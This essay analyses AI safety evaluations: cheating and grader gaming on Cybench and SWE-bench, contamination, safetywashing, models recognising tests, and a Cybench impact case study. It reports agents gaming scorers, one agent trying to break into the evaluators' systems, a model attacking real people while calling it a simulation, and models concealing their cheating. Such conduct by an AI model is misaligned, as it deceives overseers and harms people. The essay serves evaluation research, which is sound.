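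A developer may also gain from an alarming score, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Leicht made this argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy* when OpenAI's o1 was new. Frightening results draw attention to the evaluator and suggest that the developer is ahead, so both have a reason to favour them over careful estimates of how often a model misbehaves. Leicht also noted that some evaluators share funders with groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, which opponents can easily criticise.

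The same result can also support opposite conclusions, because worried readers focus on the model's dangerous behaviour and sceptics focus on the evaluators having prompted it. Leicht's most important claim for test builders is that each alarming result followed by an ordinary release makes the next alarming result easier to ignore. If so, wider adoption of a test could reduce its influence.

Anthropic publicised a "striking leap" in the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and sceptics and believers disagreed over what the benchmarks showed, much as Leicht would expect. But Epoch AI's combined index supported the claim, and Anthropic withheld the model from general sale, which makes it less likely that the claim was just marketing. The case therefore counts against the idea that alarming results never change a release. It does less to answer Leicht's concern about norms, because Anthropic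 acted voluntarily and outside its own framework, and no other company has to do the same.

As a remedy, Leicht proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, attach a recommendation to each result, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". This would make false alarms easy to count. It would also require whoever took on the job to judge how much risk is acceptable, which many evaluators avoid doing.

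### Cheating on tests of AI agents

An AI agent with internet access can find the answers during a test, even if they were never in its training data. In late 2025, the American centre, then called CAISI, searched its old test logs for cases of this and of "grader gaming", in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. The logs included runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software and automatic tests check the fix.

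| Benchmark | What the model did | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Looked up how a later version of the software had fixed the bug | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 |

The effect on scores depends on the size of the benchmark. In a benchmark of 498 tasks, five tasks are worth one percentage point, but a single Cybench task is worth 2.5. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that were checked tried to guess an answer on at least one Cybench task, though none succeeded.

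CAISI used AI models to review the logs because people could not read them all. It made these reviewers oversensitive at first, so they might flag any internet search, and refined their instructions as staff checked the results. NIST recommends combining several independent reviewers and giving them the intended solution so they can recognise a different approach. People confirmed every successful case in the table, but the AI reviewers may have missed others.

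Some of the fault lay with the evaluators. CAISI had not told the models that they couldn't look up Cybench walkthroughs, and it once left an answer in a file that the models could open. On another benchmark, its rules were so strict that they forbade research a human expert would normally do. It has since clarified its instructions, taken its coding tests offline, and limited internet use in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. Each restriction removes a shortcut but may also make the test less like real work, so benchmark builders have to decide which kinds of internet use are part of the skill they are testing.

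British testers found the same problem in newer models. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. In one case, staff had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

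Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Attempts to cheat showed no clear trend with capability, and UK AISI thinks training methods matter a good deal. NIST had warned that cheating might become a bigger threat as models improve. The finding and the warning could both be right, because a more capable model might cheat no more often but be harder to catch.

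Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on long-term trends and other scores that OpenAI had shared. Someone tracing the test's influence would therefore find it reported prominently in an assessment that relied on other evidence for its conclusion.

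### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking software engineers to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, which left 500. Reporting scores on it became standard among developers, and OpenAI used the scores to track progress under its safety framework. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting the benchmark and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

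One problem was that the tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that helped it guess an unstated requirement.

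Together these faults can make a very high score a reason for doubt. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, so the model failed only about 30 problems and must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed or memorized what the tests required, or some of the problems may have been solvable after all.

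Anthropic checked for memorisation by having an AI reviewer compare each of Mythos Preview's fixes with the original and estimate the probability that the model had copied it. Mythos Preview remained well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, after the suspicious problems were removed. The company concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and gains on private tests support this. But it also found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems. A comparison between two models can be valid even if contamination makes either score misleading, which matters when a framework or regulator relies on the absolute score.

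OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found some contamination, but less. It also recommended more tests with privately written tasks, and accepted that they cost more.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can mislead even if nobody cheats, because it may mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and examines how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

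They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. If B is the table of scaled scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the models' capability scores are B · PC₁. This single number per model accounted for about 71% of the variation.

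For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
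| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks was about 0.68. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general ability at least as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability.

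Sometimes a measure tracked accuracy because of its formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus P(1 − P), where P is the accuracy. Lower scores are better. A model with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model with 80% confidence and 90% accuracy is less well calibrated, yet it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a knowledge test. A measure that kept only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

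A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability isn't necessarily worthless or gamed, since more capable models may really make fewer mistakes that matter for safety. But a company can't credit its safety work for an improvement that would have come from a larger model anyway. Warnings from a benchmark's builders may not prevent this. BBQ's unambiguous questions were meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used them as a safety measure.

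They also considered WMDP safe from this misuse, because more capable models look worse on it. That is true, but a correlation of −0.88 means that ordinary benchmarks could predict most of the ranking. WMDP might add information about how much a model knows, but not about which of two models knows more.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Later work supports the idea that tests of behaviour can measure something separate from a model's general quality. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models it tested, was among the most likely to choose a dangerous action.

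Whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can also depend on the scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. Models' average success rate on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test. The share of safe records they correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models, so a benchmark builder who checks only a few models can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

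R-Judge's main score also rewarded models for labeling every record unsafe. The score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Benchmark builders can find this kind of flaw in minutes by scoring a program that always gives the same answer.

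### When a model recognises the test

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and they may behave better then than in real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless to evaluators and act differently after release. This mainly threatens tests of behaviour, but a model could also hide a capability by underperforming on purpose. Models can do this when told to, but CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the British institute had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously.

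Outside evaluators have already had to qualify their conclusions. Before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, an external partner tested whether early versions would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case in which the model started to do so unprompted. But in 12% of these runs the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and in one experiment it was right 78% of the time when asked to tell real use from imitations. It could therefore have recognised many tests without mentioning them. According to the findings Anthropic published, this substantially limits what the result can show, and the rate of zero should be treated with caution.

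Apollo had been more pessimistic about Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo as saying that it had found no egregious misalignment, but that the model often mentioned being tested. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The article exaggerates in describing Apollo as effectively unable to do its job, because Apollo was explaining why a quick test could not support a reassuring conclusion.

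Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. During UK AISI's July 2026 security incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they might install, while wrongly stating that these people were part of a simulation. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation isn't real. A developer can't dismiss such a result by pointing out that the model knew it was in a test, because models sometimes believe they are being tested when they are in real use.

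### Signs, remedies and true feedback

Test builders and users can watch for several signs that a score no longer means what it did.

| Sign | Likely problem | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall on rewritten questions of similar difficulty | Memorised answers | Fresh or private items |
| A model passes tasks that experts consider nearly impossible | Contamination, cheating or a faulty task | Read the transcripts and audit the tasks |
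| A model succeeds by an unintended route | Loopholes or unclear rules | Clear rules, hidden checks, and a failing mark for cheating |
| A safety score rises with every larger model | The test measures general ability | Report the correlation across many models |
| A capability score is low, but the developer says little about its methods | Weak elicitation | Have an outsider repeat the test with more effort |
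| A model behaves well but often mentions tests | Recognition of the test | More realistic tasks, and comparison with real use |

All of these take time, which evaluators often lack before a release. UK AISI says checking for cheating already slows its work. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings, but developers decide whether to grant it.

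Most of the problems in the table did not arise from anyone's adoption of the test, so they are not the kind of feedback that characterizes complex work. Cybench's walkthroughs came from the original hacking competitions. SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests would have been faulty even if no company had run them, and a safety score can track general ability even when no developer is trying to raise the score. Benchmark builders with enough expertise can find and fix such defects, and CAISI's published methods should make this easier for the next team.

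Contamination may be only partly due to a benchmark's popularity. SWE-bench Verified took its problems from popular software that would have been in training data anyway. But when OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only a task's label in the benchmark, the model reproduced details of the problem and its fix. This suggests that the training data also included copies or discussions of the benchmark itself, which would be a result of its popularity. However, the label includes the number of the original code change, so the model could have recalled the details from the software project instead.

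Feedback can also work through people's choices. Ren and colleagues describe how early image-recognition researchers proposed robustness measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers drifted towards measures that did not. Leicht's worry about ignored warnings would be another feedback loop, in which repeated use of a test weakens the response to it. Neither account shows how often such feedback occurs with safety tests at AI companies.

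The most serious possible loop starts when developers use tests to find bad behaviour and then train it away. If the training removes only the behaviour that tests can detect, models will look safer as they get better at avoiding detection. That would be Goodhart's law in its strong form. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults. Nobody has shown that this loop is under way. METR thinks an ordinary test before release could not rule it out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

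## Tracing the effect afterwards: Cybench from publication to retirement

Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that Stanford researchers published in August 2024, left an unusually full public record. A US government institute ran it within about two months, Anthropic tracked it for well over a year, and in early 2026 Anthropic's models began solving every task the company gave them. It is fairly easy to prove that people used the test but much harder to show that it changed what they did. Evaluators in other fields have developed methods for that second problem.

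### Methods for judging a contribution

A randomised experiment would give the clearest answer. A funder could offer half of its benchmark teams help with software and introductions to companies, offer the other half nothing, and compare how many tests from each group companies adopted. But the funder would need about 62 teams in each group, or 124 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, attracted nearly one hundred entries, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. An experiment on companies' decisions would be even harder, because only a few companies release leading models and none is likely to let researchers choose at random which test results its executives see.

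Contribution analysis does without a control group. It tests each step of a programme's causal story against the evidence and against other explanations. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide for agricultural researchers, the former Canadian government auditor John Mayne describes six steps:

1. State the question about cause and effect, how certain the answer needs to be, and what else might explain the result.
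2. Draw the programme's theory of change, with the assumptions and risks behind each link.
3. Gather the existing evidence on results, assumptions and other influences.
4. Write the story of the programme's contribution, and find its weak links.
5. Look for new evidence on those links.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still weak.

Mayne recommends asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference. An evaluator can usually judge this, even when many things influenced the outcome and there may be no meaningful answer to how much of it the programme caused.

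What people already know determines how far along the chain the evidence has to reach. Someone evaluating a vaccination programme only has to confirm that people were vaccinated, because the results of earlier programmes show that immunity follows. A benchmark builder needs evidence beyond publication and even adoption, because nobody has established that widely used tests lead to safer decisions.

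Process tracing helps assess individual links by sorting evidence by how much it can prove. A claim that fails a "hoop test" is rejected, but passing proves little. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly supports a claim, though failing it doesn't rule the claim out. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) also describes a "doubly decisive" test, which confirms one explanation and excludes the others. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely find evidence that strong.

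Timing often supplies a hoop test, because a cause must come before its effect. Cybench won one of SafeBench's three first prizes, worth $50,000, in spring 2025. The prize announcement already listed the American institute as a user of the benchmark, so the prize cannot have persuaded the institute to start using it.

For a smoking gun, imagine a memo in which an executive cites a Cybench score as the reason for delaying a model. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% estimate that the score influenced the decision. Such a memo would surface in 30% of cases where the score mattered and in 1% of cases where it didn't. If the evaluator finds the memo, the estimate rises to

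(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.88

and if not, it falls only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is typical. TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide for evaluators in higher education, makes a related distinction between unavailable evidence and evidence that contradicts a claim. Missing evidence limits confidence, whereas contrary evidence should lead the evaluator to revise the explanation and test the new version.

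Both methods require judgment. World Bank IEG's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* notes that evaluators now apply contribution analysis in such varied ways that it has become unclear how to assess its quality. An evaluator should therefore publish the evidence behind each verdict, so readers can disagree with one link without rejecting the whole account.

Both methods are easiest to use when somebody can draw the chain in advance, as in complicated work. When people keep finding new uses for a test, two other methods may fit better. An evaluator who arrives late can use outcome harvesting, which means collecting evidence of what has changed and then working backwards to see whether the programme contributed. Developmental evaluation suits a team that has barely started, because the evaluator works alongside the team and helps it adapt while its aims are still changing.

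After finding cheating on Cybench, the American centre restricted internet use in its later cyber tests. Outcome harvesting would have identified this effect, but a planned chain would probably have missed it, because the builders had not listed better testing rules among the benchmark's purposes.

### What Stanford built, and who paid

Cybench came from two Stanford groups, one that applies data science to law and policy and one that studies large AI models. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, Andy Zhang, a fellow in the first group, built it with a team of computer science students and three senior professors. The Cybench paper has 27 authors.

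Cybench contains 40 tasks from four hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. The tasks cover six categories, including cryptography, web security and software reverse engineering. In one task, a model has to notice that a login page's code contains the username and password, then exploit a programming error to get past the one-time passcode. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest.

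Cybench included a solution script for every task, so that software could check automatically that the task still worked. It also divided tasks into smaller questions, which allowed partial credit. In the first tests, each model had one attempt at each task, with a limit of 15 actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%), and the weakest model solved 2.

*Cybench* also sets out a rough theory of change. The Stanford team wanted to give policymakers, AI developers and researchers better evidence about what models could do, and hoped it would inform regulation. The British institute and OpenAI already had hacking tests, but had not released them for others to run. The Stanford team published everything, including code for an AI agent that could attempt the tasks. On the Cybench website, the team explains that its tests had not revealed significant risks and that it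 expected publication to do security more good than harm.

The paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2,937,000 to Stanford for a benchmark of AI agents' hacking ability, led by Percy Liang, one of Cybench's authors. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024, a month before the paper came out. The team must have done most of the initial work by then, so the grant probably also covered later research. Using the full $2.9 million to calculate Cybench's value for money would therefore probably overstate its cost.

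### A dated record of its use

Stanford announced *Cybench* on 19 August 2024, according to the benchmark's launch page. The table counts months from that August. "Per attempt" is the average success rate on a single try, and "within ten" is the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten tries.

| Date | Months | Model | Tested by | Tasks and attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | Stanford | 40 tasks, 1 attempt | 17.5% |
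| By October 2024, published in November | 2 (3 to publication) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | US institute | 40 tasks, 10 attempts | 26.5% per attempt, 32.5% within ten |
| December 2024 | 4 | OpenAI o1 | US institute | 40 tasks, 10 attempts | 34.5% per attempt, 45% within ten |
| Early 2025 | About 6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5 attempts | About a third within five |
| November 2025 | 15 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 35 tasks, 30 attempts | 89% per attempt |
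| February 2026 | 18 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 tasks, 30 attempts | 100% per attempt |
| February 2026 | 18 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 tasks, 30 attempts | 96% per attempt |
| April 2026 | 20 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 tasks, 10 attempts | 100% per attempt |

The two government results come from US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on Claude and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on o1. These abbreviations stand for the names the American and British institutes had at the time. Anthropic published the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result in a post on its own testing. The last four scores come from one chart in the Mythos Preview system card, and their dates are when Anthropic released or announced the models. According to *Section 3*, a web summary of that card's chapter on hacking, Anthropic left out five tasks because of limits in its computing infrastructure.

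The scores do not measure progress cleanly because the testers used different methods. The American institute let models take up to 100 steps per attempt and gave them more tools than Stanford did. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.3% per attempt in the institute's test, compared with 17.5% in Stanford's. The October version scored only 1.2 percentage points higher in the same test. Most of the nine-point difference between the first two rows of the table therefore came from the change in testing or from chance.

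Anthropic probably began using Cybench at about the same time as the government. It described Cybench as a test it had tracked "for over a year" in a post about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in autumn 2025. That would put its first use no later than autumn 2024. The American centre kept using the benchmark too, since its search for cheating covered runs by GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. An independent leaderboard at Princeton University has scored nine agents on Cybench.

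Secondary accounts overstate government use of Cybench. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals describes both governments as having used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the SafeBench announcement also lists the British institute as a user. According to both joint reports, however, only the American institute ran Cybench. The British one used its own collection of 47 challenges, 32 of them private and 15 from a student competition. It may have run Cybench on another occasion, but not in these two tests. An evaluator who relied on the funder's and prize-giver's accounts would have counted two government adoptions instead of one.

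Accounts also differ on when the benchmark became saturated. AI World, a news site, quotes Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, in which the company called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". The site gives the model's score as about 100% with 30 tries at each task and treats Mythos Preview as the first model to reach 100% on a single try. These two measures can differ widely, because a model that succeeds on only one attempt in ten has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30. But Anthropic's April chart also gives Opus 4.6 a full score per attempt, so February 2026, 18 months after Cybench was published, is the better date for saturation.

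Anthropic ran the benchmark on Mythos Preview two months later, but continued use shows only that the test was still convenient. Cybench was designed to grow and "to remain relevant for years to come", but it still had 40 tasks in April 2026.

### Which links the evidence supports

In Mayne's modest form, the question is whether Cybench made a difference to how governments and companies tested or released models. The verdicts below follow the impact chain, with an extra row for changes in how people test.

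| Link | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Funding helped produce the benchmark | Shown, but not the cost | The paper thanks Open Philanthropy |
| Outsiders ran it | Shown | The American institute's reports and Anthropic's publications |
| They reported the results | Shown | Public scores for named models |
| A threshold depended on the score | Unsupported at Anthropic | Its July 2026 policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks and names no public benchmark for any threshold |
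| A decision about a model changed | Unsupported in 2024, contradicted for Mythos Preview | The scores gave no new reason to act |
| Testing practice changed | Plausible | New internet rules at the American centre, and harder tests at Anthropic |
| Less harm occurred | Unsupported | No public evidence connects the benchmark to a prevented attack |

The first three links are as well supported as this kind of evidence allows. A government report lists all 40 tasks with each model's success rate on each one, so there is no reasonable doubt that the institute ran them. To use Cybench, the American institute still had to adapt it to the testing toolkit Inspect and fix errors that remained in some challenges despite Stanford's automatic checks. A ready-made Inspect version would have helped, but a motivated user can evidently adopt the benchmark without one.

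No score in the dated table uses the smaller questions that Stanford wrote for partial credit. Several team members had helped write or approve these questions, which would have made the benchmark more sensitive when models could solve few whole tasks. The institute instead gave models more attempts, perhaps because that required no change to the scoring. Benchmark builders could ask likely users which features they want before spending months on them.

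The verdict on testing practice is only "plausible" because other experience could have led to the same changes. The American centre, for example, also found cheating on coding tests. Anthropic needed harder hacking tests once its models improved, whichever benchmark showed the improvement first.

### What would have happened without Cybench

In its half of the joint tests, the British institute tested the same models at about the same time, but with challenges other than Cybench's. The difference between the two halves therefore suggests roughly what Cybench added.

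Cybench added little to the assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new version solved 32.5% of Cybench tasks within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, a difference smaller than the measurement error. On the British tasks, the new version solved 90% of those at technical non-expert level, compared with 82% for the best earlier model, and 36% of those at apprentice level, compared with 29%. Neither set of results suggested a large jump in hacking ability.

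The results of the two halves differed more for o1. The British institute found that it did no better than existing models, but on Cybench it solved 18 tasks within ten attempts, while the best earlier models solved 14. It solved every task that any of them had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. This was the clearest finding that only Cybench provided, but the evidence was weak. o1 solved one of those three tasks only once in ten attempts. If o1 were really only as capable as an earlier model that solved 14 tasks, a split of four tasks to none would still arise by chance about one time in eight (P = 0.125).

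The American institute also had alternatives. Researchers had already released InterCode-CTF, with tasks aimed at high-school students, and the NYU CTF Dataset, with university-level ones. Cybench compares one of the hardest NYU tasks to a Cybench task that took the first human team 45 minutes. Of the 18 Cybench tasks that o1 solved, only three had taken the first team more than 45 minutes. The NYU set might therefore have been nearly hard enough for the models of late 2024, though solve times from different competitions are hard to compare. Cybench's harder tasks probably mattered more in 2025, when an easier test would have saturated sooner.

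The American institute might eventually have built its own challenges. Britain's AI Security Institute had been building progressively harder cyber tests since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But such work takes time, and the American institute needed a test quickly. NIST announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, ten days after Stanford announced Cybench. The most reasonable claim for Cybench is that it gave the institute a professional-level test for its first joint evaluations, when the likely alternatives were an easier public set or a delay. Some of its early adoption therefore seems due to good timing, which another team couldn't easily copy.

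The call for proposals behind Stanford's grant also funded three other teams to build cyber benchmarks. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a grant of $2,077,350 to one of them, awarded in the same month as Stanford's. Open Philanthropy also recommended $800,000 for hacking benchmarks at the University of Illinois and $1,721,079 for a benchmark at the University of Maryland. Together with Stanford's grant, these total about $7.5 million, or 30% of the $25 million that the funder eventually committed through the call. If Stanford's team had failed, one of the others might have taken its place, though probably not by October 2024.

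It is easier to imagine Anthropic using a different outside benchmark. The company already ran other hacking tests, and the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 list Cybench after separate tests of web attacks, cryptography and networks. Anthropic valued outside tests partly as a check that it was not "simply teaching to our own tests", and another sound benchmark could have met that need. Cybench had the advantage of being available early, and each new result made the series more useful for comparison.

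### Whether any decision depended on it

The 2024 tests meet one necessary condition for having influenced release decisions, because the institutes gave their initial findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before release, when the companies could still have acted on them. But the Claude result was within the margin of error of earlier models, and even o1 solved no task that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. In both reports, the institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release. Outsiders can't rule out that a company found the scores reassuring anyway, but there is no public sign that either company would have chosen differently without them.

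A test can be valuable as a warning system even if its results never change a decision. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 80% of Cybench's tasks, officials would have had a reason to call Anthropic before the release. For the o1 test, specialists from the US cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency, who could have recognised an alarming result, read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave their views on its strengths and limits. Cybench therefore plausibly had this kind of value, but that depends on what officials would have done if a result had been alarming.

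Anthropic's choice to restrict Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability is the strongest candidate for a decision that Cybench changed. Cybench could have caused this choice only if its score distinguished Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had made generally available two months earlier. Both models scored 100%, so the claim that Cybench caused the restriction fails this hoop test, whatever Anthropic's staff remember about their reasons. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's attacks on real software, which also suggests that Cybench was not the cause.

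Earlier scores may still have had a gradual effect. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its best model could solve about a third of the Cybench challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% for its best model a year before. That rise could have persuaded the company to spend more on realistic hacking tests, including those that later revealed what Mythos Preview could do. Such an effect is plausible and would be important, but the only public evidence for it is the order of events, which would be the same if staff had simply noticed the models improving.

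Mayne's fifth step is to look for new evidence where the story is weakest, which here means interviewing the people involved. An evaluator could ask staff at the American institute what they would have run in October 2024 if Cybench had not existed, and whether anyone outside the cyber team discussed the score before release. At Anthropic, the most useful questions would be who requested harder hacking tests, when, and what evidence they gave. A dated planning document that cites Cybench would be close to conclusive evidence that Cybench influenced the request. Recollections are weaker evidence, because people may exaggerate a benchmark's role once they know it became well known. Evaluators should start before staff leave and while messages are still easy to find.

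### A prizewinner with little documented adoption

Cybench is worth tracing only because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens to benchmarks. Comparing it with a less visible benchmark, BackdoorLLM, partly guards against this bias. BackdoorLLM tests attacks that plant hidden behaviour in a model, for instance by tampering with its training data. The two benchmarks shared first prize in a competition, and the builders of each received $50,000.

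There is much less public evidence of BackdoorLLM's use than of Cybench's. When the Center for AI Safety announced the prizes, it named three users of Cybench and none of BackdoorLLM. The contents pages of the joint government report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet list HarmBench for testing safeguards but not BackdoorLLM, and the o1 report did not cover safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card lists dozens of other tests but has no section on BackdoorLLM.

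The contrast suggests that a good benchmark may not find users on its merits alone. A panel gave both entries the same prize after judging them on how clearly they assessed safety, how beneficial progress on them could be, and how easy they were to evaluate. By then, one already had users at a government institute and a leading company, while the other had no comparable users on record.

This comparison can't show why Cybench appears in more of the reports than BackdoorLLM. The two benchmarks measure different things, and only Cybench matched a concern that governments were already pursuing. The 2023 US executive order on AI had named cybersecurity as a major risk and called for more work on benchmarks. An outside institute can also run hacking challenges on a finished model, but it usually can't poison the model's training data. BackdoorLLM may have influenced academics or security teams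 who don't publish system cards. Searching the reports where Cybench appears favours Cybench, so a fair comparison would search equally hard wherever each benchmark's likely users would leave evidence of using it.

The New York University project would be a closer match, because it shared Cybench's funder, call for proposals, award month and subject. If its benchmark was just as sound but few people ran it, that would count against the explanation that Cybench was used simply because governments wanted cyber tests. An evaluator could then look for differences in timing, difficulty, software or contacts. The two projects would still not be identical, because the university and its partner New Foundry were to study "cyber operations", which may be broader than Stanford's hacking challenges. A funder could make such comparisons much easier by asking every team in a round to report, a year after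 publication, who had run its test, even if nobody had.
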